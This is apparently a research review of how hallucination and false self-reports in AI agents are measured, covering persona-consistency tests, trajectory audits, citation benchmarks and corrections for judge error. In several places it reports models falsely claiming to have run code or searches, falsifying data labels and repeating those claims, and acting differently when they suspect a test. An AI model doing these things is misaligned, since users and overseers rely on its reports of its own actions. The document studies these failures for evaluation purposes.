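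Roles also change what an agent may say about itself. Bhat and colleagues instructed the model not to reveal that it was a simulator, so they wanted it to answer "I'm a student." A claim to have saved a file or run a search is different, because the user may rely on it whatever character the agent is playing.

HotpotQA can't detect any of these failures because it doesn't assign the agent a profile, and its exact-match metric scores only the final answer. Despite its name, OpenAI's PersonQA doesn't test personas either, because its questions are about real people.

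### Four prompting styles on persona questions

Bhat and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of scaffolds on persona questions. They put a profile in each model's system prompt and asked about the persona's name, age and gender. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Prompting style | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.2 | 68.4 | 49.6 | 39.1 |
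| Chain of thought | 80.7 | 81.0 | 65.1 | 64.5 |
| ReAct | 76.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 | 61.6 |
| Reflexion | 82.0 | 78.5 | 62.1 | 65.7 |

With all four models, ReAct beat direct prompting but trailed chain of thought. However, the ReAct agent probably had no tool to call. Bhat and colleagues name none, the profile was already in the prompt, and the ReAct responses they print are ordinary conversational replies. If so, the comparison tests a prompt format and can't show whether retrieved text keeps an agent faithful to its persona.

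Many of the errors may also have little to do with identity. One question asks the persona to reverse the letters of its last name, and another asks how many birthdays it would have celebrated if it had one every five years. A model can state its assigned name correctly and still fail to spell it backwards, much as DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Writing out the steps helps with such puzzles. Another question asks whether the persona was born with XX or XY chromosomes. The sample profiles do not mention this, so any definite answer has to add information that is not in them.

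The ranking also changed with the form of the question. When Bhat and colleagues listed possible answers, Mixtral's score with direct prompting rose from 39.1% to 75.0%, a bigger gain than any prompting style had produced on that model. ReAct then overtook chain of thought on Mixtral (84.8% against 76.9%) and, narrowly, on GPT-4o.

On open-ended questions, graders scored how well each response fitted the profile, from 1 to 5. Three models were tested on three sets of questions, giving nine comparisons between direct prompting and Reflexion. A GPT-4 grader scored Reflexion lower in all nine, and human experts scored it lower in seven. Most of the gaps are small, but the results do not suggest that reflecting on an answer brings it closer to the persona. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise warns that generic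 reasoning does not necessarily keep a model in character. It reports better results from reasoning steps designed for role-play, including working out the character's psychology before replying.

### A choice that the model never wrote down

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can stick to a choice it has not stated. The model received ten numbers, or ten named things such as animals, and had to choose one secretly. A second model then tried to identify the chosen item by asking yes/no questions. After each answer, the researchers asked the first model which item it had chosen, using a separate copy of the dialogue so that the question did not affect the game.

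The drift rate is the number of times the reported choice changed, divided by the number of turns. Luo and colleagues also had another model look for answers that contradicted each other. In each cell, the arrow goes from the ordinary model to its reasoning variant:

| Model and game | Drift rate | Dialogues with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6, numbers | 17% → 29% | 43% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, numbers | 38% → 54% | 81% → 29% |
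| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, numbers | 100% → 71% | 0% → 0% |
| Seed-1.6, named things | 11% → 11% | 0% → 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, named things | 38% → 27% | 41% → 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, named things | 12% → 33% | 3% → 2% |

Reasoning increased drift in three comparisons and reduced it in three, although one of the reductions was only from 11.3% to 11.1%. Luo and colleagues nonetheless write that reasoning often makes drift worse. Reasoning had a clearer effect on contradictions, which it greatly reduced in three comparisons. Some of the drift may be random, because the researchers removed randomness from the ordinary models' word choice but could not do so for some reasoning variants, including Claude's. Judging from the percentages, each model was probably tested on about 20 dialogues for numbers and 40 for named things, and many of these shared their opening turns.

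When a model in a game says it has picked a number but hasn't written it anywhere, that claim may be false. Unlike a person, the model may have nothing to remember, and may just produce whatever answer fits the dialogue so far. Luo and colleagues report that the choice shifted unless they put it explicitly in the context, so a scaffold could avoid the problem by saving the choice in a note that the other player can't see.

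They also tried training Qwen-2.5-14B not to drift. For each turn t, the training added a penalty

D_KL(P_t ‖ P_initial)

where P_initial gives the probabilities that the model assigned to the ten items when first asked, and P_t gives those at turn t. The penalty, called KL divergence, grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. It cut the drift rate from 37% to 14%, but every dialogue still contained a contradiction. Ordinary training on contradiction-free dialogues did the reverse, cutting contradictions from 100% of dialogues to 14% while drift fell only to 32%. A model can therefore learn to name the same item each time without answering questions about it consistently.

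### Interrogating persona agents

*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests whole identities rather than a secret number, using methods from a declassified CIA report on interrogations by the Hungarian secret police. A questioner model asks ten basic questions, such as the agent's age and family, and then forty follow-ups that build on the agent's answers. If the agent says it taught at Berkeley last semester, the questioner might ask for the exact course code and look it up online. At the end, the questioner repeats the basic questions.

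This test expects invention. An agent may make up a career, but the details have to agree with each other and with the real world. One agent gave a website address for a tour company, and a search found that nobody had registered the domain, so the claim counted as refuted. Kim and colleagues interviewed 63 people and eight groups of ten persona agents. The table includes six of the groups:

| Who answered | Turns with a substantive answer | Turns with a self-contradiction | Checked claims refuted |
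|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 6% | 5% |
| Nemotron Personas | 71% | 3% | 3% |
| DeepPersona | 62% | 2% | 2% |
| Human Simulacra | 74% | 12% | 11% |
| Character.ai | 81% | 25% | 21% |
| Consistent LLM | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| OpenCharacter | 11% | 46% | 30% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that no group of agents matched the people overall. But their measure of internal consistency combines the share of substantive answers, S_coop, with the share of turns free of contradiction, S_nc:

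2 · S_coop · S_nc / (S_coop + S_nc)

An agent that dodges questions therefore scores badly even if it says nothing false. This scoring is reasonable for an agent standing in for a survey respondent, but dodging a question is closer to abstention than to hallucination. When only contradictions and refuted claims are counted, five of the eight groups did better than the people.

Dodging questions also makes contradictions rarer, because the agent makes fewer claims that could conflict. Consistent LLM's 4% contradiction rate is misleadingly low, since its agents gave a substantive answer in only a fifth of their turns. Dividing contradictions by substantive answers roughly corrects for this and gives about 20% for Consistent LLM, 7% for people and 4% for Nemotron Personas.

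Five of the eight groups, including Nemotron Personas, DeepPersona and Human Simulacra, ran on the same model, Gemini-3-Flash. Among these five, the share of turns with a contradiction ranged from 2% to 12%, so the profile and the scaffold seem to matter as well as the model. The exact ranking of the groups is uncertain because each had only ten agents.

Some agents changed basic facts about themselves when the questioner repeated a question, and one changed its year of birth from 1999 to 1944. However, the interrogation does not compare the answers with the assigned profile, so an agent that ignored its profile and consistently played a different person would pass.

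An agent can also pick up the wrong identity from the conversation. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) had groups of five GPT-3.5 agents with different nationalities discuss international politics. About once in every 200 messages, an agent spoke as a member of a nationality other than its own. Telling the agents to debate and defend their own views lowered this to about once in 5,500. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

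### Persona and task in one growing context

An agent that plays a character usually has a task as well, and both share a context that grows with every turn. *Decoupling Logic from Persona* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) tested whether this harms task performance, using small models on a laptop. In one of its two tasks, a user who has slept badly plans to drink three energy drinks before a pitch to investors. The right advice is to avoid caffeine, take a 20-minute nap and use cold water. The agent has to give this advice in the voice of a manga character, after a chat history in which it has already tolerated an energy drink.

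One version of the agent did everything in a single prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, its score fell from 0.67 with no history to 0.15 with the most history. Most of this drop was due to formatting, because 95% of the runs with the most history lacked the structured output that the scoring program needed, and those runs automatically score 0.15. When Nakatsu and Wang looked for the right advice anywhere in the text, the score still fell from 0.78 to 0.38.

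The other version, which Nakatsu and Wang's company developed, splits the work between two model calls. The first generates the advice from the current message and some health readings, without the persona or the history. The second puts the advice into the character's voice. The advice score stayed at 0.66 throughout, but this was bound to happen because the first call received the same prompt however long the history was.

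A more informative test also gave the misleading history to the first call. With the most history, Llama still scored 0.65, while Gemma-3-4B fell to 0.15, as it had with a single prompt. At least for the smaller model, then, the protection came from keeping the history out of the first call. The split also did not guarantee that the user heard the right advice. When both the history and the user's message were long, the character's spoken line, generated by Llama, included only 38% of the required actions, although the prompt listed them.

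The experiment measures the quality of the advice, so it can't show whether a long context makes the agent contradict its persona. It also can't separate the effect of the persona from that of the bad advice in the history. With no history, adding the persona barely reduced the quality of Llama's advice. The museum could still try the same split design, with one call searching for the elevation without a persona and a second writing the reply as Iris. Replies would be slower. On Llama, the split version took 28 seconds, compared with 18 for the single prompt.

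### What models say about their own actions

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. In one conversation, the model claimed to have used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. It tended to defend such claims when challenged.

To catch a false claim of this kind, a grader needs a record of what the model did, because a made-up account of a search can read exactly like a true one in the conversation. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, uses the term "false self-presentation" for misstatements about a system's actions, access, capabilities, memory or identity. Graders compare the system's statements with tool outputs and other records, and they don't have to decide whether it meant to deceive.

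OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of this kind. The first measures how often the model's final message on a coding task contains misleading statements, such as false reports of completed actions, tool access or checks. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. The second test gives the model a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't disclose that the tool was unavailable, and Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The Llama agent that claimed to have found "Kelp" by searching online would also have failed this test.

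These ratios are good evidence of improvement but not of how often either model misleads ordinary users. OpenAI chose coding tasks that were likely to provoke dishonest reports, and ran both tests without the instructions it normally uses in its products to discourage such reports. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford also criticize the system card for leaving out details, such as the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark.

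In a more realistic test, both models redid the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A monitoring model flagged less serious misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. Overclaiming success is a typical example, but the flags also cover behaviour unrelated to false reports. Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so some of its better behaviour might not carry over to real use. But Astra still had 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol when OpenAI left out the runs in which either model mentioned a test.

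The card also reports a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the models did simulated research. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or failed to correct them.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. Such a report could reveal that a model never ran a search it claimed to have run. But the report is also a model's statement about its own actions, so a developer would still have to check it against the trajectory.

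## Audits of whole agent runs and of answers written with web search

Checking an agent's statements against its trajectory takes a lot of reading. Yao and colleagues labelled 200 short runs by hand in 2022, but a research agent may now retrieve hundreds of documents for one report. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) had two people check every action and claim in 20 runs for *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, and one pass took 25 to 50 hours. Larger audits therefore rely on models for much of the judging.

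### Freezing a run at a risky moment

An agent rarely does the same thing twice, so a hallucination may disappear when a researcher repeats the task. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by searching existing agent tests for situations that tend to produce hallucinations and saving the agent's whole context just before the critical step. A model then generates only the next action, and a second model judges whether that action is faithful to the task instructions, the history of the run and what the agent can currently observe.

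The frozen moments are of six kinds:

- a question outside the scope of the task
- a page that did not change as expected
- a goal that the agent cannot reach
- unclear instructions
- a history that already contains repeated or failed actions
- a distracting pop-up

In one case, an agent in a simulated company had to message colleagues about their invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but its click command was malformed and Mike's chat stayed on the screen. The agent continued as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

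Zhang and colleagues call the malformed click a wrong action and attribute it to poor knowledge of web interfaces. They call writing to "Mark" a hallucination because it contradicted the agent's own observation, in which the window still showed Mike's name. A task score would record one failure without distinguishing the two mistakes.

They report that hallucinations persisted in the leading models of 2025, and that open models were closer to closed ones than expected. The measured rates don't apply to ordinary runs, because every test starts from a frozen moment where trouble is likely. If such moments came up in 5% of runs and a model hallucinated in 40% of them, only 2% of runs would contain an error of this kind. Each test also stops after one action, so it can't show whether the agent would have noticed Mike's name a step later.

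The categories are also fairly broad. Repeating a completed step counts as being unfaithful to the run's history, whereas under the 2022 labels it was a reasoning error.

### Finding the step where an error began

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify the step that led an agent run to a false answer. They collected 693 runs, averaging 7.6 steps, from seven agent frameworks, mostly using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Ten annotators with graduate-level training marked 443 of the runs as hallucinated and chose the responsible step in each.

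A run τ counts as hallucinated if its answer y(τ) differs from the reference answer y*. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that would result from correcting step t and continuing from there. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would fix the answer:

t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* }

One of the runs shows how an error passes from plan to answer. The question shows three circles, one inside another, with radii 4, 6 and 7. They form three regions labelled X, Y and Z, and the agent has to subtract the smallest area from the largest. The regions are an inner disc and two rings, but at step 1 the agent planned to calculate two rings and the whole outer circle:

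| Stage | Correct version | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Inner disc, inner ring, outer ring | Inner ring, outer ring, whole outer circle |
| Calculation | 16π, 20π, 13π | 20π, 13π, 49π |
| Answer | 20π − 13π = 7π | 49π − 13π = 36π |

All the arithmetic after step 1 is correct, including the Python tool's output and the final subtraction, so a checker that looked only at those steps would find no errors. The agent had calculated the two areas it needed, 20π and 13π, but its answer was wrong only because the plan also treated the whole circle as a region.

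Of the 13 models that Liu and colleagues tested as auditors, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the responsible step 41.1% of the time. Picking a step at random from a run of average length would succeed about 13% of the time. On tool-use errors, the best result was only 11.6%, or about 12 of 103 runs. Longer runs were also harder to audit, with GPT-5 finding the step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps but only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. The task is difficult for people too, since the annotators initially agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time.

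These figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary runs. Before the annotation, Liu and colleagues had four models judge each run and removed every run on which all four agreed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the four, so the test includes only runs on which they disagreed with each other or with another model. The filtering also means that 443 out of 693 does not estimate how often agents hallucinate.

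Because the definition depends on the final answer, a run that invents a fact but still ends correctly counts as error-free. Some of the labelled errors are not inventions. For example, one agent listed twelve Asian monarchies with access to the sea but gave the total as eleven. Other categories cover false information from search results or a user, which an agent may have repeated faithfully.

### Errors in planning, searching and summarising

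Zhan and colleagues audited the visible steps of six research agents, which plan a series of searches, read the results and write a report. (The name is Zhan, not Zhang.) They divided each run into single actions and claims, and each request into separate requirements. A small language-inference model handled the clear-cut claims, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the rest. Their taxonomy has four parts:

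| Category | What goes wrong | What the audit measures |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A claim has no support in the retrieved pages (fabrication), or only in a page other than the one cited (misattribution) | Share of claims |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves useful evidence but does not use it | A penalty score from 0 to 1 |
| Intent | The plan misreads the request or leaves out a requirement | Shares of actions and of requirements |
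| Propagation | A planned action builds on an earlier hallucination | Share of actions |

Only fabrication clearly fits the narrower definition of hallucination. A misattributed claim is supported by some source, but not the one cited. An agent that overlooks a good page or a requirement may produce an incomplete report without stating anything false.

The noise score is based on clusters of retrieved passages, grouped by topic and ranked by relevance. An ignored cluster of S passages at rank R adds a penalty of S × N / R, where N is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent did use. For example, if the agent skipped a three-passage cluster in second place but used four lower-ranked clusters, the penalty would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. The score is the total penalty divided by an approximate worst case, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that the agent ignored 30% of the evidence.

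| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score | Neglected requirements | Actions built on a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | Not visible | Not visible |
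| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

The first two columns add up to 22% or 23% for four of the six agents, so those four differed more in the kind of grounding error than in the total. All the rates come from a stress test. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 tasks because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and made each of the other 25 impossible by changing a detail in an answerable question.

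Fifty of the tasks had short answers, and their scores show how little accuracy alone can reveal. Salesforce had the highest overall accuracy, 40%. It rejected 20 of the 25 impossible questions but answered none of the 25 answerable ones correctly. An agent that always reported no answer would have scored 50%. Gemini answered three of the answerable questions correctly and rejected none of the impossible ones. OpenAI's agent got seven right in each group, which gave it a lower overall score than Salesforce although it was clearly more useful. (Each agent had two attempts per question and got credit if either was right.)

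### How early errors spread

Zhan and colleagues name propagation as a major cause of failure, but in the last column of the table, at most 1.8% of actions built on a hallucination. That column leaves out false claims that led to further false claims. To include them, Zhan and colleagues graphed the errors of three agents, linking two errors when a language-inference model classified the earlier one as supporting the later one. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. Salesforce had fewer of these errors early in the run, and more than 40% of its errors came in the last third.

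The 57% is less striking than it looks, because an early error has more of the run left in which to reappear. Suppose that errors occur evenly throughout a run, and that an error's chance of leading to another is proportional to the time remaining. With t running from 0 to 1, the share of source errors in the first third would be

∫₀^⅓ (1 − t) dt / ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = (5/18) / (1/2) ≈ 56%

So the published figure could arise even if early errors were no more likely than later ones to cause further errors. A link in the graph also shows only a possible dependency. If an agent misreads a page and repeats the mistake in its notes and then its report, the error in the report may come from the notes or directly from the page. Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into a model's history, and their experiment is stronger evidence that early errors cause later ones.

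The evidence for what Zhan and colleagues call homogeneity bias, a preference for information that many pages repeat, has a similar problem. Among the most relevant clusters of passages, agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. But a cluster counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, so larger clusters are more likely to count even if the agent has no preference. For example, if every passage had a 16% chance of being used, an agent would ignore 84% of single passages and 71% of pairs.

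### Why an audit can't identify the faulty component

An audit can show where an error first becomes visible, but several parts of a system might have produced it. In the circles example, the label "planning" fits the first step, but the same false plan would appear in the trajectory whether the model misread the diagram, the scaffold gave it a poor description of the diagram, or the prompt required a plan too early.

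Comparing the six research agents doesn't settle the matter either, because they differ in their models, search engines, prompts and number of pages read. Zhan and colleagues suggest that Salesforce's agent ignores less of the useful evidence because it retrieves from a narrower range of sources. That is plausible, but testing it would require running the same agent with a wider search. The audit also covers only the steps that each company displays. Grok shows no planning, so its planning errors can't be counted.

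On 20 tasks, Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 inside the Salesforce agent and left the rest unchanged. The share of propagation late in the run went from 43.4% to 42.7%, and the agent's reliance on early evidence hardly changed. They conclude that these patterns come from the workflow, not the model.

This is useful evidence about where errors fell, but it doesn't show whether the models made similar numbers of them. GPT-5 could have fabricated much less and still had the same distribution of errors over the run. "The workflow" also includes the planner, the search tool, the memory and the summariser, and the experiment does not separate their effects. A pattern produced by the scoring method, as the cluster pattern might be, would also persist when the model changed.

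### Cited claims in a conversation

Other audits examine the finished answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second model continues each conversation with two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for every factual claim.

The judge, built on GPT-5-mini, looks up the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited a real paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to the paper, SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time. For coding, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it includes a package, import or function call that doesn't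 exist.

Fan and colleagues ran only two models both with and without web search. Each cell gives the hallucination rate without search, then with it:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
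| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The rate rose only for Opus on coding and GPT-5.2 on legal cases, and both increases are small enough to be due to chance. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* lists about 30% for both models with search, which is right for Opus but too low for GPT-5.2.

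The effect of search on other models is unknown because the judge could not open the links that Gemini's search returned, and the open-weight models' interfaces had no built-in search. Without search, these models' average hallucination rates ranged from 61.9% for Gemini 3 Pro to 80.1% for Kimi-K2 in thinking mode. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025, so newer models may well do better.

The very high rates without search are partly due to the instructions, because requiring a model to cite sources from memory strongly encourages invented ones. On research questions, 38.6% of Opus's claims had a bad reference without search, compared with 7.0% with it. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 28.1% and 6.4%.

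Search did less to make the claims match their sources. With search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's research claims still included content that the source did not support, down from 73.8% without search. For Opus, the figure fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. These are mostly faithfulness hallucinations, in which the paper is real but the model misstates it. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDF files from the search results, so they often could not check the details. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopaedias and GPT more research papers. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from citing pages it could read.

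Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates tended to rise from turn to turn on the subjects that required citations, but fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to follow-up questions that narrowed the task, for example to fixing one function.

### Testing with or without search

In HalluHard, GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than Opus without web search but more with it, so a ranking from one condition doesn't necessarily hold in the other.

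One reason to test models with search on is that many people use them that way, and errors from memory can be a poor guide to the errors those people will see. In OpenAI's charts of false claims in biographies for its 2025 models, the highest rate for any model was 37.7% with browsing disabled, and 5.7% in the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers two fewer models. Search can also make an old test too easy to be useful. GPT-5-thinking scores 95.1% on SimpleQA with search and 55% without, and because about 3% of the questions are faulty, the score with search has little room to rise. Fan and colleagues wrote harder questions for this reason.

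The result of a test with search depends on the model, but also on which pages the search engine returns and whether the model can open them, and both can change from month to month. Fan and colleagues exclude retrieval errors, such as a search that returns irrelevant documents, from their definition of hallucination. Turning search off removes the search engine's effect on the result and makes it possible to compare models that have no search tool. It also shows what a model does when it lacks evidence, which matters to users because searches sometimes fail.

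That behaviour matters most for obscure facts. In a separate test of 350 short questions without citations, Fan and colleagues found that models often abstained when asked about invented artworks and research papers, but guessed about real ones that few people have heard of. The term for this on the leaderboard is a "dangerous middle zone", in which a model knows just enough about a subject to produce a likely-sounding detail. A search tool may find the missing detail, but it may also return a page that mentions the artwork without it. Testing that case requires a third condition, with search on and the answer missing from the results, as in the experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues.

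## Why hallucination rates of different architectures are hard to compare

Two published hallucination rates can differ because one agent hallucinates more than the other, but also because the researchers counted different things, used graders with different error rates, or tested too few runs. Most of these measurement problems have a known remedy, though some remedies are expensive.

### Answers, claims, steps and runs

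The share of answers that contain a hallucination depends on how many claims each answer makes. If 2% of an agent's claims are false and the errors are independent, 2% of its one-claim answers contain a hallucination, compared with 64% of its 50-claim reports. A rate per claim can be misleadingly low, because an agent can halve it by padding every report with obvious truths.

Other rates are calculated per step. *ReflAct* (2025), a successor to *ReAct* that makes the agent reflect on its current state and its goal, reports a "hallucinated action rate", which is the share of actions that draw an error message such as "Nothing happens". This rate counts failed commands even when the agent has stated nothing false, and it misses false thoughts that precede valid commands. Some scores also mix units. In their audit of research agents, Zhan and colleagues score intent errors by adding a share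 of actions to a share of requirements, and they warn against summing their four main categories.

Publishing the number of runs, the number of claims per run and the number of false claims in each run would let readers work out whichever rate they need. A museum visitor who asks Iris one question cares about the rate per answer, while an editor checking a long report cares how many false claims are in it.

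### Abstention

An agent that declines to answer some questions has two error rates. In this example, each agent receives the same 100 questions:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 100 | 60 |
| Right | 70 | 45 |
| Wrong | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions | 30% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers | 30% | 25% |

B makes half as many errors per question but only slightly fewer per answer, and it gives 25 fewer right answers. Which agent is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer cancels out c right ones, A scores 70 − 30c and B scores 45 − 15c, so A scores higher until c reaches 5/3, after which B does.

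The rates per answer also cover different questions, since B probably skipped the harder ones. If A made only 9 errors on the 60 questions that B answered, its error rate on those would be 15%, well below B's 25%. A study could also compare them fairly by making A abstain on the 40 questions where it is least confident. Studies should report right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and runs that end without an answer separately. The last group includes the format failures that stopped about half of Qwen2-7B's HotpotQA runs.

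### Errors by the grader

Large studies usually have a language model judge the runs. The judge's sensitivity is the share of hallucinated runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves alone. Together they determine the rate that a study observes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two agents both hallucinate in 14.3% of runs, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 for both. One agent gives short answers, for which the judge's specificity is 0.9. The other produces long runs, which contain more that the judge can wrongly flag, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.8. The observed rates are then 20% and 29%, although the true rates are equal.

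Judges of real agent runs make errors at least this large. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents as successes or failures. The most precise model judge recognised 83% of the successes, but 30% of the runs it passed were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks missed 44% of the successes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies from 76% to 91% on 931 runs by phone agents, depending on the judging method and the model. The researchers warn that misjudging even 10–15% of runs can change the ranking of agents substantially. A judge can do better on other tasks. In *iPrefBench* (2026), also a test of phone agents, a judge with a detailed rubric agreed with people on 97 of 100 runs.

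These figures measure success, and hallucination may be harder to judge. Liu and colleagues gave models a question and the full run but no reference answer. GPT-5 classified 70.6% of runs correctly, and eight open models averaged 47.7%, no better than guessing. However, the team's screening had made those runs unusually difficult.

What the judge reads matters as well. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built 100 clean runs of a customer-support agent and 300 runs that each contained one inserted fault, so the correct labels were known exactly:

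| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only the request and reply | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, told to check each step | 86% | 0% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check each step | 99% | 100% |

If 14.3% of an agent's runs had faults like these, the first judge would report a rate of 37% and the second 12%. However, the second judge missed most faults of the type that matters most for a study of hallucination. It caught only 9 of 50 replies containing an invented promise that a customer might rely on.

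### Correcting the observed rate

If a study measures its judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the short answers, this gives (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 14.3%. The long runs also give 14.3% when corrected with their own specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which comes from medical screening, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from examples that people have also labelled, and they include the uncertainty of those estimates in the final margin of error.

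That uncertainty can be large because the formula divides by only 0.6, which magnifies any error in the estimates. If people labelled 100 clean and 100 hallucinated runs, the corrected rate for the long runs would still have a margin of error of about 11 points, however many runs the model judged.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the labelled examples as on the runs under test. Correcting the long runs with the short answers' specificity would give 27% instead of 14%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for several models can bias the comparison between them. In an analysis of the web-agent runs cited in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to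 48% among the longest. Something other than length may have caused the drop, but one correction would still not fit both groups.

Researchers can measure the judge's errors separately for each kind of run, but this takes many labels. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. The share of target runs that fell in groups with enough examples rose from 21% with 600 labelled runs to 80% with 4,800.

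Their preferred remedy is for people to check a random sample of each agent's runs and use the results to correct the judge's rate. In the simplest version, the judge flags 29% of 1,000 long runs, and people check 100 of the 1,000, chosen at random. If the judge flagged 29 of those 100 but people find hallucinations in only 14, the judge's rate is 15 points too high on the sample. Subtracting 15 points from the overall rate gives an estimate of 14%. This correction works however the judge's errors vary from run to run, because the sample comes from the runs under test, but with 100 checks the estimate still has a margin of error of about eight points.

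In a partly simulated test with four agents, a single correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random checks, the largest average error was below 0.3 points.

Correcting for the claim checker's errors could lower the rates reported in the audit by Zhan and colleagues. The checker was 95.2% accurate on FEVER and 87.3% accurate on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. For four of the agents, it flagged about 22% of claims as fabricated or misattributed. If it was equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, the true rate would be about 19% at the FEVER accuracy and 12% at the SciFact-Open accuracy.

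### Sample size

A comparison needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of runs per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With a 5% risk of a false alarm (z = 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference (z = 0.84), it takes about 217 runs per arm to distinguish hallucination rates of 6% and 14%, the rates among correct answers in the original ReAct study. That study labelled 50 per arm, a sample that would detect a true difference of this size about a quarter of the time at best.

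An inaccurate judge increases the number of runs a study needs. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, true hallucination rates of 6% and 14% become observed rates of 14.2% and 19.8%. The gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 5.6, so the study needs about 700 runs per arm.

*Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) illustrates the problem in a larger sample. A plain prompt produced hallucinations in 124 of 450 responses (27.6%) and a ReAct prompt in 101 of 450 (22.4%). The paper calls the reduction great, but if the responses were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take over 1,100 responses per prompt.

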